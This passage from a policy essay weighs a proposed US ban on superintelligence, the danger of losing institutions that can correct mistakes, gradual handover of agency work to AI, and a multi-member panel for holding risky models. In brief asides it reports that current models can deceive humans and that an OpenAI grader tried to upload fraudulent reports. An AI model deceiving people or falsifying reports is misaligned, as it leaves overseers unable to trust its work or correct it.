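The September bill's pause is easier to lift than the one in an earlier bill by Sanders. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* (March 2026) quotes a clause under which construction could resume only after Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The September bill's pause can end without a second vote, but only if the department is working. If Congress created the department and then refused to fund it, the pause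 could last for years.

A mistake in the permanent ban would be much harder to correct. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale in late 2026 arguably qualify. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans, which current models already have. If the ban covered too much or too little, Congress would probably have to pass another law to correct it. Once a system was destroyed, nobody could study what had made it dangerous, although destroying a truly dangerous system may be worth that loss.

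Opponents expect a ban to move development elsewhere. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI also thinks that action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, but it concludes that the ban must be worldwide. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. An agreement looks unlikely for now, since President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. China already has strong open models, so a year's pause in the United States alone could give Chinese developers the lead, unless they rely heavily on copying American models.

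Winter and Bullock also fear that the powers to enforce a ban would outlast the reason for it. The new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, and courts could send violators to prison for up to 20 years. A president could use such a department against a company he disliked, as they believe the government has already done with other powers. An expiry date would limit that risk, but a deadlocked Congress could then let the ban lapse, which would worry anyone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal.

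The bill's sponsors reply that voluntary restraint has failed. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and Anthropic has since weakened its promise. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

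It is also unclear what could show that a permanent ban had become a mistake. MIRI argues that people can truly test a theory of how to control superintelligence only once, by building a superintelligence. If so, no experiment during the ban could prove that lifting it was safe. Scientists might still reach agreement through theory, as they did about the atmosphere in 1945, but their error in 1954 is a reason to be wary of such agreement. A correctable ban would need an agreed standard of evidence short of proof, and so far neither MIRI nor the bill's sponsors have proposed one.

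### Losing the institutions that correct mistakes

Even without a disaster, people could lose the ability to correct mistakes. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems could do all that work, a government that ignored an election might face no effective resistance. It would then permanently fail Popper's test of whether citizens can dismiss their rulers. A company far ahead of its rivals might gain similar power. Toner notes that AI safety researchers have come to take this danger more seriously. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher outside that community, considers centralised power a worse threat than a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

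This danger makes it harder to choose a response to the other dangers, because whoever controlled a single, closely guarded AI project would be hard to remove. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it. Governments could do the same with an off switch, for example by requiring the consent of a court and a legislative committee. That protects against abuse by one office, but it also slows an urgent shutdown.

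People might also hand over control gradually. Suppose a welfare agency lets an AI system recommend decisions, then lets it decide simple cases, and finally stops training staff to decide any. The agency could easily have reversed each step at the time, but after ten years nobody there can do the work or recognise a bad decision. MIRI makes a similar point about whole economies: the more they depend on AI, the more they would lose by switching it off. AI systems already do some of the checking. One was the OpenAI grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports.

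Airlines have faced a small version of this problem. In 2013 the FAA urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of autopilots could weaken the skills they need when automation fails. An agency could likewise switch off its AI system for a day each year and measure how well the staff cope. This would be an inexpensive test of whether the agency could, in practice, reverse its decision to use the system.

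### A separate rule for final mistakes?

A society could judge most AI rules by how easily they can be reversed, how much experimentation they allow and how quickly they produce feedback, and adopt a stricter rule for harms from which it could not recover. But it is hard to tell in advance which harms those are. California's law counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, but neither number measures whether a society could recover. A society might recover from a pandemic that killed ten million people but not from a seizure of power that killed no one.

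Any institution that tried to draw the line would allow some dangerous models and restrict some harmless ones. Suppose it reviews 200 models, of which two could cause a final disaster. If it catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will restrict about twelve models, about ten of them harmless. Most of its restrictions would therefore be mistakes, and somebody needs to be able to notice and lift them. The three criteria still apply to the restrictions, even though they cannot make the dangerous models safe to try.

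Developers have too much to gain from calling their own models recoverable, and the Fable 5 order shows how little outsiders learn when an executive agency decides alone. A legislature could define the kinds of harm that count and let an independent panel judge individual models. Because a short delay is easier to undo than a release, any one of the panel's five members might be allowed to impose a 30-day hold, but extending it would require a majority.

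If each member independently raised a false alarm about one harmless model in ten, 41 percent of harmless models would be held for a month, but fewer than 1 percent for longer. If each member also missed a dangerous model 30 percent of the time, almost every dangerous model would be held at first. About 16 percent would be released after the month, unless the members had learned something new by then.
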